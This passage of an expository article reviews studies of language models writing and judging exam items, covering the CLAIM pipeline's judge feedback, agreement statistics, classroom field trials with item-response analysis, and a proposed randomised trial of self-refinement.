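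The item now ends "Mara's remark is an example of ____." The new wording makes "verbal irony" a correct answer, and a student could also defend "humour". Neither is in the key, so the model would have to repeat the completeness attack on the revised item.

Naming the attacks is probably better than a general request to find problems, but the completeness attack still relies on the model to think of answers missing from the key, whereas it can test listed answers directly. In a companion paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, the same five researchers (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in answer keys for synonym questions. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, caught 86% of the wrong answers they had added but only 15% of the right answers they had removed.

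GPT-5.1 recovered 57% of the missing answers, but it also proposed additions to 84% of the keys that were already complete according to the reference dictionary. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that the dictionary lacks, but the model was clearly adding words whether or not the key needed them.

### How rejected items return to the prompt

A commercial language model then scores each item. It is not one of the ten models that wrote the items, which reduces the risk of a model favouring its own work. It applies more than 100 criteria, and the weakest area limits the overall score. An item passes if it scores above 0.85.

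The program adds three items the judge accepted and three it rejected to each new prompt, along with the judge's criticism of the rejected ones, and tells the model to name the mistakes it must avoid. It also turns the judge's criticisms into rules, each consisting of a problem and its correction. In one rule, the problem is an explanation that gives a capital B one round part, and the correction is that it has two. The collection grew to 44,844 rules, sorted by standard and item type, and each prompt includes ten of them.

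This part of the loop depends entirely on external feedback, because without the judge the program could not identify which items to present as failures and would have no corrections to store. The five attacks, by contrast, are intrinsic self-correction, although the researchers chose what to attack.

The judge's feedback is also unreliable. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, when the judge rescored fill-in items, it upheld only 25% of its rejections but 96% of its passes. Many of the "mistakes" in later prompts may therefore come from items the judge would have accepted on another try.

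The program also sorts criticisms into categories by keyword and tries to include rules from different categories in each prompt. When GPT-5.1 relabelled 450 failed items, it confirmed only about 5 of the 87 "phonetics" labels, so the rules in a prompt may be less varied than their labels suggest.

### The results

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the items in the final run:

| Item type | Items | Passed |
|---|---|---|
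| Multiple choice | 2,644 | 99.1% |
| Multiple select | 2,652 | 98.4% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 3,778 | 96.5% |
| All | 9,074 | 97.8% |

About 199 items failed, 133 of them fill-in items. The gap between item types was much larger for some other models. In an earlier run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 192 items of each type for grade 11, and 99.5% of the multiple-choice items passed, compared with 69.8% of the fill-in items.

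### What the pass rate certifies

No students answered any of these questions, so the pass rate is not direct evidence of how well they measure anything. For example, 97.9% of the items labelled easy and 97.4% of those labelled hard passed, which means the judge usually rated their difficulty as matching the label. Only field testing could show whether students find the hard items harder.

The judge's overall consistency does not settle the matter either, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. The judge changed its verdict on only about 6% of multiple-choice items and 7% of fill-in items when it scored them again. But *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes model judges that were highly consistent on repeated tests and still strongly influenced by the order in which they saw the answers.

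Chen and colleagues therefore had three other models judge 390 of the items without seeing the original verdicts. They used 100 randomly chosen items of each type, plus 30 of each type that the commercial judge had rejected. The new judges had a simpler rubric, which asked them to reject only serious defects. These are the shares of the random items that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Multiple choice | Multiple select | Fill-in-the-blank |
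|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial judge | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 95% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 96% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 99% |

With the final run's mix of item types, these rates would give an overall pass rate of about 92% with GPT-5.1 as the judge, 84% with Gemini and nearly 100% with Qwen3. The ranking of item types is more stable than the overall pass rate, since fill-in items had the lowest pass rate with every judge.

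The commercial judge's kappa with each of the other judges was only about .13 after the researchers adjusted for how rarely it rejects items in production. Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is .18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but .77 if the agreements are split almost evenly.

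Rare rejections are only part of the explanation here. The published rates imply roughly these verdicts for a typical thousand items:

| | Commercial judge rejects | Commercial judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 rejects | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1 accepts | 14 | 900 |

The two judges agree on 91% of the items, but they mostly reject different ones. GPT-5.1 accepts 14 of the 22 items that the commercial judge rejects, and rejects 78 that it passes. (Kappa for this table is .12, close to the .14 reported for GPT-5.1.)

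The other judges did not agree much better with one another. On the sample with extra rejected items, where kappa tends to be higher, the commercial judge's kappa with the three models was .43, .33 and .12, and the models' kappas with one another were .40, .12 and .10. The commercial judge is therefore not an outlier, but its 97.8% measures the share of items that satisfy that one judge rather than the share that are sound.

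Gemini and GPT-5.1 both rejected 9.9% of the fill-in items that the commercial judge had passed, compared with 1.0% of the multiple-choice items. Their most common reason for rejection was that the key left out a correct answer. Incomplete keys could be a serious weakness in CLAIM, but GPT-5.1 tends to add answers to keys that are already complete, which suggests that some of these rejections are mistaken. No human experts checked the items, so it is unclear how many rejections were correct.

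### Closed and open answer sets

Chen and colleagues explain the gap between item types by the answers the model has to consider. In a multiple-choice item, the model makes up all the options, so it has to ensure only that one of four is right and the other three are wrong. This is a *closed* answer set. For a blank, the set is *open*, because the language determines which words fit and the model has to find them all. A key passes only if it avoids both kinds of error:

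P(pass) = P(no wrong answer included) × P(no right answer left out)

If a model avoids each kind of error 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 96% of its keys have neither.

Facts outside the item also determine whether a multiple-choice key is right, so the contrast with fill-in items is slightly overstated. A model that has wrongly learned that blood entering the right atrium is blue will produce a bad item even though it wrote all four options. But it has only four options to check and can choose distractors that are clearly wrong, while the writer of a fill-in item can't control which other words fit the blank.

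The companion paper tests the idea on tasks where the complete answer is known. The researchers gave models lists of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and scored the results with F1, which combines sensitivity and precision and has a maximum of 1. Qwen2.5-14B scored .48 when it had to list all the matching words and .76 when it judged them one at a time. It scored above .99 when it wrote a short program to apply the rule, so it understood the rule but was bad at producing the full list.

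This problem largely disappeared when stronger models could reason before answering. GPT-5.1's score for listing the words rose from .67 to .98. All the models in CLAIM used extended reasoning, so difficulty listing words in one pass probably does not explain their fill-in failures. Synonyms may still be a problem, since no simple rule generates them, but the researchers did not test synonym lists with reasoning.

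The commercial judge's criticisms also suggest that incomplete keys are only part of the problem. Across all runs, the judge rejected 2,586 fill-in items. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, it rejected 316 of these for a missing answer and 33 for a wrong extra answer, about 13% in total. In a sample of 150 failed fill-in items, 37% had a difficulty level that did not match the label, usually because the item was too easy. Models tend to write common phrases, so a reader may be able to fill a blank after "badge of" without understanding the passage. However, criticisms from GPT-5.1 and Gemini suggest that the judge may have overlooked many incomplete keys.

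### More rules, different errors

About 12 fixed rules were enough for multiple-choice items. For fill-in items, the researchers kept adding rules in response to failures. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade 12 items:

| Round | Rules, approximately | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 89% |
| First revision | 25 | 92.7% |
| Second revision | 35 | 91% |
| Third revision | 42 | 93.2% |

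The drop after the second revision may be noise, because a batch's pass rate changed by 1.8 points on average when the judge rescored it. Changing the model helped about as much as adding the rules. With a mature set of rules, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 96.7% on grade 12 fill-in items.

The researchers also read all the failed items in each round, usually 10 to 12. After they added rules against accepting too many answers, the number of keys with wrong extra answers fell from 8 to 3, while the number with missing answers rose from 2 to 4. They see this as a possible trade-off, with stricter rules making the model leave out good answers along with bad ones.

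That is plausible, but the total fell from 10 to 7, so the rules may have reduced errors overall. The two additional omissions could easily be due to chance. The early rounds may also have been unusual. They had four keys with extra answers for every one with missing answers, while the judge's criticisms across all runs had nearly the reverse ratio.

### Training a copy of the judge

If a small open model could learn to imitate the commercial judge, a developer could screen items cheaply. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on about 40,000 of the judge's verdicts and tested it on 3,593 others, of which 6.7% were rejections.

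| Training | Rejected items flagged | Flags that were correct | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always answer "pass") | 0% | – | 93.3% |
| Verdicts | 8.3% | 55.6% | 93.4% |
| The same, with rejected items repeated | 22.1% | 28.0% | 91.0% |
| The same, with the judge's reasoning | 63.1% | 15.2% | 73.9% |

The last version found far more of the rejected items, but about 85% of its flags were false alarms. The researchers conclude that the model learned to write verdicts in the right form without learning to tell good items from bad ones.

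This judgement seems too harsh. The published figures imply that the last version flagged 63% of the bad items (its sensitivity) and passed about 75% of the accepted ones (its specificity). Maeda and Lu's classifier, which learned from a testing programme's decisions, reached 64% and 81%. The copy's precision is much lower mainly because so few items here were bad. If 34% had been bad, as in the state tests, about 56% of its flags would have been correct.

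The training data also limited what the copy could learn. If the judge upholds only a quarter of its rejections of fill-in items, even a perfect imitation would fail to predict many of them. The copy agreed with the judge least often on fill-in items, at 59%, compared with 89% on multiple choice. A larger model might do better, but it would still be trained on inconsistent verdicts.

### How much the self-review contributed

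It is unclear how much the hostile review contributed to the 97.8% pass rate, because every item in the final run went through both stages and the run also used a strong model, detailed instructions, examples and stored corrections. The researchers' comparison of five models on grade 12 fill-in items also used both stages throughout, so it doesn't isolate the review's effect either.

Only two models wrote fill-in items both with and without the review:

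| Model | With self-review | Without self-review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.2% of 429 | 77.9% of 4,665 | +6.2 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8% of 169 | 76.5% of 85 | −3.7 points |

Neither comparison is matched, because the versions without self-review came from an earlier method and Chen and colleagues were improving the rules throughout the project. Kimi's pass rate on grade 12 fill-in items rose from 68.6% to 88.5% in about a week as the rules accumulated, so better rules could explain its whole 6.2-point gain. GPT-OSS-120B's loss is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot determine the review's effect from these figures. They built a program to test each component separately, but report no results from it.

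CLAIM therefore provides no evidence on whether self-review improves test items. Its high pass rate does not show that the review helped, because when most first drafts are good, a review has few bad items to fix and many chances to make good ones worse.

For a fair test, experts could compare the draft and corrected version of each item without knowing which is which. CLAIM already produces both versions.

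## What students' answers show

In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, Isley, Gilbert and colleagues gave generated questions to about 1,200 students at US colleges, whereas CLAIM's items were not given to students. This is the most relevant field study of self-refinement so far, although its loop never rewrites a question.

### Refining the prompt instead of the question

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did all the writing and judging. For each course, the loop works like this:

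1. The model receives the course description, the syllabus and past homework or exams. It also sees five questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised US exam. It writes one multiple-choice question with a key.
2. In a separate request, the model judges the question and replies only "Keep" or "Remove". Grounds for removal include repeating an earlier question, testing a concept outside the course materials, and asking about course logistics.
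3. The program puts the question into the next writing prompt as a good or bad example, up to five of each.
4. Once 20 questions have passed, the model reviews each one's key, suitability and difficulty. The program drops any question that the model finds unsuitable or whose key it disputes.
5. The ten questions that the model considers hardest become the exam. If too few are left, the program generates 20 more.

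One rejected question asked biochemistry students which mistake would get their report returned ungraded. The program discards the question and shows it to the model as a bad example, without giving a reason, whereas Self-Refine would have the model rewrite it. Once the prompt holds five good and five bad examples, it stops changing, so further judgements don't improve later questions.

The judge in step 2 does not see the key. The only protection against a wrong key is step 4, where o3-mini checks its own answers.

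The loop also let similar questions through. In a sample exam on programming languages, four of the ten questions are about combining different styles of programming in one language. The judge was supposed to remove repeats, but its prompt may have contained only some of the earlier questions.

### Two kinds of exam in 91 classes

Isley and colleagues recruited 182 classes, mostly in science and mathematics, and analysed results from 91. Near the end of the spring 2025 semester, 1,208 students in 71 classes took exams generated for their courses. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, answered ten AP questions that o3-mini had picked from a set of 24 to suit each course. Neither the students nor their teachers knew where the questions came from.

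The researchers did not assign the exams at random, so the two groups differed in subject and perhaps in ability. To compare the groups, the researchers gave every student the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of the semester. They then fitted the two-parameter model to the answers from this test and the exams together, assuming that each student's ability stayed constant between the two.

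| | Generated questions | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest reliability of a ten-question exam, on average | 0.79 | 0.72 |

The generated questions were clearly easier, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.65 for the difference in difficulty. The interval for the difference in discrimination was −0.09 to 0.25, so the two kinds of question may be equally good at separating stronger students from weaker ones.

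The writing prompt specified an exam on which an average student would score about 50%. The exam was easier than that, even though the program had kept the questions that the model rated hardest. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) points out that most evaluations of generated questions assess the writing, not whether labels such as difficulty are accurate. Picking the questions rated hardest may also favour defective ones, because a model can rate a question as difficult when it has no good answer.

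*Reliability* here means the share of the variation in students' estimated abilities that reflects real differences instead of measurement error. It depends on how much information the questions give about a student of ability θ:

information = sum of a²P(1 − P) over all the questions

reliability = information / (1 + information)

A question gives the most information when the student has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If all ten questions were equally difficult, a discrimination of 1.3 would give a peak of 10 × 1.3² × 0.25, or about 4.2, and a discrimination of 1.2 would give 3.6. The actual peaks averaged 3.85 for the generated exams and 2.61 for the AP exams. Roughly half of this gap seems to come from the AP questions being more spread out in difficulty, which makes an exam less precise at any one ability level but useful across a wider range.

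The AP questions were not an ideal benchmark either. The program chose the hardest suitable ones first, on the assumption that college classes would find AP questions easy, but students got most of them wrong. When many students guess, their answers depend more on luck, so a question distinguishes strong students from weak ones less well.

Still, the averages, which come from about 12,000 answers, are good evidence that most of the generated questions worked. A set of mostly nonsensical questions could not have separated students this well.

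### Seventeen students per question

The study cannot show whether the loop helped, because no class answered unfiltered questions. o3-mini might have written equally good questions from the course materials and the five AP examples without any judging. The researchers could have tested this by giving some students the first ten drafts for their course, or the questions that the judge removed.

The study also provides little information about individual bad questions. An average discrimination of 1.3 could mean that every question scored about 1.3, or that nine in ten scored about 1.44 and the tenth scored zero.

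Telling these apart takes many answers to each question, and the average class had only 17 students. Suppose success on a sound question has a true correlation of .3 with the score on the rest of the test. In a class of 17, the observed correlation would be negative by chance about one time in eight. If a wrong key gives another question a true correlation of −.2, the observed correlation would still be positive about one time in five. With 300 students, either error would be very rare.

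Isley and colleagues handled the small classes with a model that pools information across questions. When few students have answered a question, the model pulls that question's estimated discrimination towards the overall average. This is a sensible way to estimate averages, but it makes unusual questions look ordinary. The model also allows only positive discrimination values, so a question that weak students get right more often than strong students could never get the negative value that would reveal the problem.

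This affects how to read the finding that none of the generated questions had low discrimination, compared with 8% of the AP questions. The 8% is only two of 24 questions, and each AP question had about 200 answers on average. That was enough data for the model to identify two weak AP questions, but the data on the generated questions may not have been enough to identify a weak one.

The overlap between questions could also have made the generated exams look better than they were. If a student who understands one question about combining programming styles tends to get the other three right, the model may count this narrow knowledge as general ability and overestimate how well the questions discriminate.

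### Generated questions beside TIMSS questions

A trial in Polish schools was better suited to finding individual bad items. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues mixed 96 items written by GPT-4o with 96 from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. In late 2024, 1,201 fourth-graders took different combinations of these items, and about 300 pupils saw each one. The statistical model allowed for negative discrimination, which means that weaker pupils are more likely than stronger ones to answer an item correctly.

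In this study, GPT-4o did not critique or revise any items, and the researchers removed only duplicates and items with obvious errors. Of the 96 items, 64 came from two new prompts and 32 were items that experienced teachers had rated highly in an earlier round.

| Problem | TIMSS (95 items analysed) | GPT-4o (96 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative discrimination | 0 | 4 |
| Low discrimination (under 0.5) | 6 | 11 |
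| Too easy | 4 | 14 |
| Too difficult | 1 | 18 |
| A wrong option that almost nobody chose | 23 | 16 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 37 | 55 |

The generated mathematics items tended to be too easy and the science items too difficult. One of the two new prompts was for challenging items, but it produced a mixture of hard and very easy ones. The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because the TIMSS items had already been through expert review and field tests, while most of the generated items had not been edited. Scores on the generated and TIMSS items were strongly correlated (an estimated .88 in mathematics and .90 in science), so the two sets measured largely the same abilities.

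The teachers' favourites did no better overall than the other generated items. Of the 32 items they had rated highly, 18 had at least one problem, compared with 18 and 19 of the 32 items from each new prompt. Three of the four items with negative discrimination were among the teachers' favourites. Four is a small number, but these results don't suggest that teachers' approval protects against the worst items. The teachers seemed to judge difficulty well in science, where only 3 of their 16 choices were too easy or too difficult, compared with 8 and 7 of the 16 science items from each new prompt.

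Muszyński and colleagues also describe some absurd drafts. In one, pupils must find the largest number that can be added to 84, which is divisible by 4, so that the result is still divisible by 4. No such number exists. When the researchers had the model solve the item, it answered 4 but noted that 8, 12 and 16 would also work. It then judged the item suitable for fifth- or sixth-graders. A check that relied on the model's own answer would have passed this item, and a pupil who realised there is no largest number would have lost the mark.

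### Good looks and weaker statistics

*Looks good on paper* compares how test questions look to lecturers with how they perform when students answer them. The generated questions came from PREPARE, a workflow for generating multiple-choice questions with a language model. When 109 university lecturers assembled a mock exam from generated and human-written questions, 45% of the questions they chose were generated. But when 336 first-year students took tests that included both kinds, the generated questions had weaker statistics overall.

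The lecturers may have been careful. They could judge whether a question was clear and relevant, but they could not see how students would respond to it. The experts who preferred the revised questions in Yao and colleagues' study had the same limitation.

A randomised trial called AHEAD found a smaller gap. The trial, reported in *Psychometric Performance and Student Perceptions of AI- versus Human-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, randomly assigned 258 first-year medical students to one of two 112-question mock exams. ChatGPT wrote one exam and Google's Gemini validated it, while senior medical students wrote the other. The human-written questions distinguished slightly better between stronger and weaker students. Students found the two exams about equally clear, relevant and difficult. The generated questions took an average of 4.2 minutes each to produce, and the human-written ones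 took 19.6.

Random assignment makes AHEAD a fairer comparison than the study of 91 classes. It has the same gap, though, because no students took ChatGPT's questions without Gemini's validation. In addition, students wrote the human questions, so the result gives little evidence of how the generated questions would compare with those of experienced item writers.

Isley and colleagues cite two smaller studies that also disagree with each other. Generated questions discriminated slightly worse than human-written ones in a study of 36 students, and slightly better in a study of 207. The differences among all these results could come from the models, the subjects or the people who wrote the comparison questions. None of the studies tested whether a model's self-critique was responsible.

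### What a critic cannot see

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested whether models can predict these statistics from the text of 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. They gave 42 models each passage, question and key, and asked for a discrimination value. For questions at the same level of English, they compared the models' rankings with rankings based on real students' answers.

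The median result was .012, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached only .172. Showing GPT-5.5 four questions with their true values helped it choose numbers in the right range but did not improve its ranking within a level.

The researchers got better results by having the models take the test. They treated each combination of model and prompt as a student and calculated discrimination from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This raised the correlation to .231, still far too weak to replace a field trial. The useful variation came mainly from differences between models. Telling a model to act like a weak or strong student did not reliably produce the right pattern.

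Training on past decisions does not seem to solve the problem either. Maeda and Lu found almost no relationship between their classifier's predictions and how well items discriminated (a correlation of −.07). The classifier flagged 66% of the items that the programme had rejected for statistical reasons, but those reasons include extreme difficulty, which it was better at detecting.

Real answers are especially useful for finding these problems:

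- *A key that strong students reject.* In the Polish trial, one generated science item had no correct answers at all, which could mean that it was far too difficult or that its scoring was wrong.
- *An option that nobody picks.* An adult or a model may find a distractor plausible when no child does. This happened even more often with the TIMSS multiple-choice items (23 of 58) than with the generated ones (16 of 57). But the researchers did not apply this test to items that at least 85% of pupils got right, which spared many of the easy generated ones.
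- *Unequal difficulty for equally able groups.* Three science items in the Polish trial were harder for girls than for boys of the same estimated ability, and one was harder for boys. The three all involved electrical conductivity, and the other was about staying healthy. Two of the four were TIMSS items, so expert review had not caught the problem either.
- *Items that test the same thing twice.* Pupils' answers to some generated items were more closely related than their general ability could explain. Two of these items turned out to ask for the area of a rectangle measuring 8 cm by 5 cm.

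A critic given both items together might have spotted the two rectangles, but predicting which distractors ten-year-olds would ignore would have been much harder.

### What the answers miss

A question can have good statistics and still be invalid. An invented premise like "the lesser aorta" can go unnoticed in a trial, and so can a false key if the course taught the same mistake. Suppose a lecturer says that blood entering the heart is blue, and the key to a question is "blue". The students who studied hardest will choose it, so the question will discriminate well. Statistics only compare students' answers with each other, so only an outside source can show that all of them are wrong.

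Students' answers may also fail to show that a question's wording gives away the answer. One question in the sample exam on programming languages asks how to support "lazy evaluation and dynamic dispatch", and only one option mentions dynamic dispatch, so a student could match the words without understanding either term. If stronger students are also better at spotting such clues, the question may look fine statistically.

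Questions on the wrong subject are hard to detect when the test rewards general ability. Isley and colleagues estimated each student's ability partly from the quantitative reasoning test. A biochemistry exam question that required only arithmetic could therefore appear to discriminate well between strong and weak students.

The statistics can also make a sound question look bad. If a class has learned a topic thoroughly, everyone may answer correctly, and the question will not distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. That is a problem for ranking students, but not for checking whether the class has learned the topic.

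So a field trial needs an expert to interpret its results, and it can reveal bad questions only after students have answered them.

### A trial that would settle it

A trial of self-refinement would have to compare questions that differ only in whether the model checked or revised them. Moore and Diana's proposal to give original and repaired items to different groups is a good starting point. Filtering needs a separate version of this design, because a self-refinement loop can improve an exam by discarding bad questions without repairing any.

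In a large introductory course, the researchers could have one model write a pool of drafts for each topic and then make three versions of the exam:

| Version | Questions |
|---|---|
| Raw | Drafts chosen at random |
| Filtered | Drafts chosen at random from those that passed the model's check |
| Revised | The same drafts as the raw version, after the model has criticised and rewritten them |

Researchers would randomly assign students within each class to a version of the test, so that differences between classes could not explain the result. All versions would have the same number of questions on each topic and share some expert-written questions. The researchers should not keep only the hardest drafts, because that would mix the effect of checking with the effect of difficulty.

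Comparing the raw and filtered versions would show how much discarding drafts helps, and comparing the raw and revised versions would show how much self-refinement helps. A developer choosing between these methods would compare the filtered and revised versions. Ideally, there would also be a fourth version in which the model rewrites each draft without criticising it first. In the mathematics experiments of Bilal and colleagues, most of the gain came from working through the problem again, and the same could be true of exam questions.

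The main result should be the share of questions that are invalid. Subject experts would review every question without knowing which version produced it, check the key against a textbook, and look again at any question with suspicious statistics. This would catch false premises that students' answers don't reveal and wrong keys that an expert might overlook on a first reading. The researchers should also record how many drafts each version used, since a filter may produce a good exam but waste nineteen of every twenty drafts.

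They would also need to know whether each version measures students' knowledge better. Scores on the same test are a poor standard because bad questions distort them. A separate exam written by experts would be a better standard, like the one Zelikman and colleagues used on a small scale.

Such a trial would be large but manageable. If 20% of raw questions are invalid and revision halves this to 10%, the researchers would need about 200 questions in each of the three versions, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 100 students per question would be enough to distinguish most wrong answer keys from chance. That makes 60,000 answers, which 1,500 students could supply by answering 40 questions each. Isley and colleagues had more students, but each answered only ten exam questions, and the generated questions were spread over dozens of courses.

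The exam should be for practice and not count towards grades, because some students would be answering questions that the researchers expect to be wrong. Everyone should receive corrected answers afterwards.
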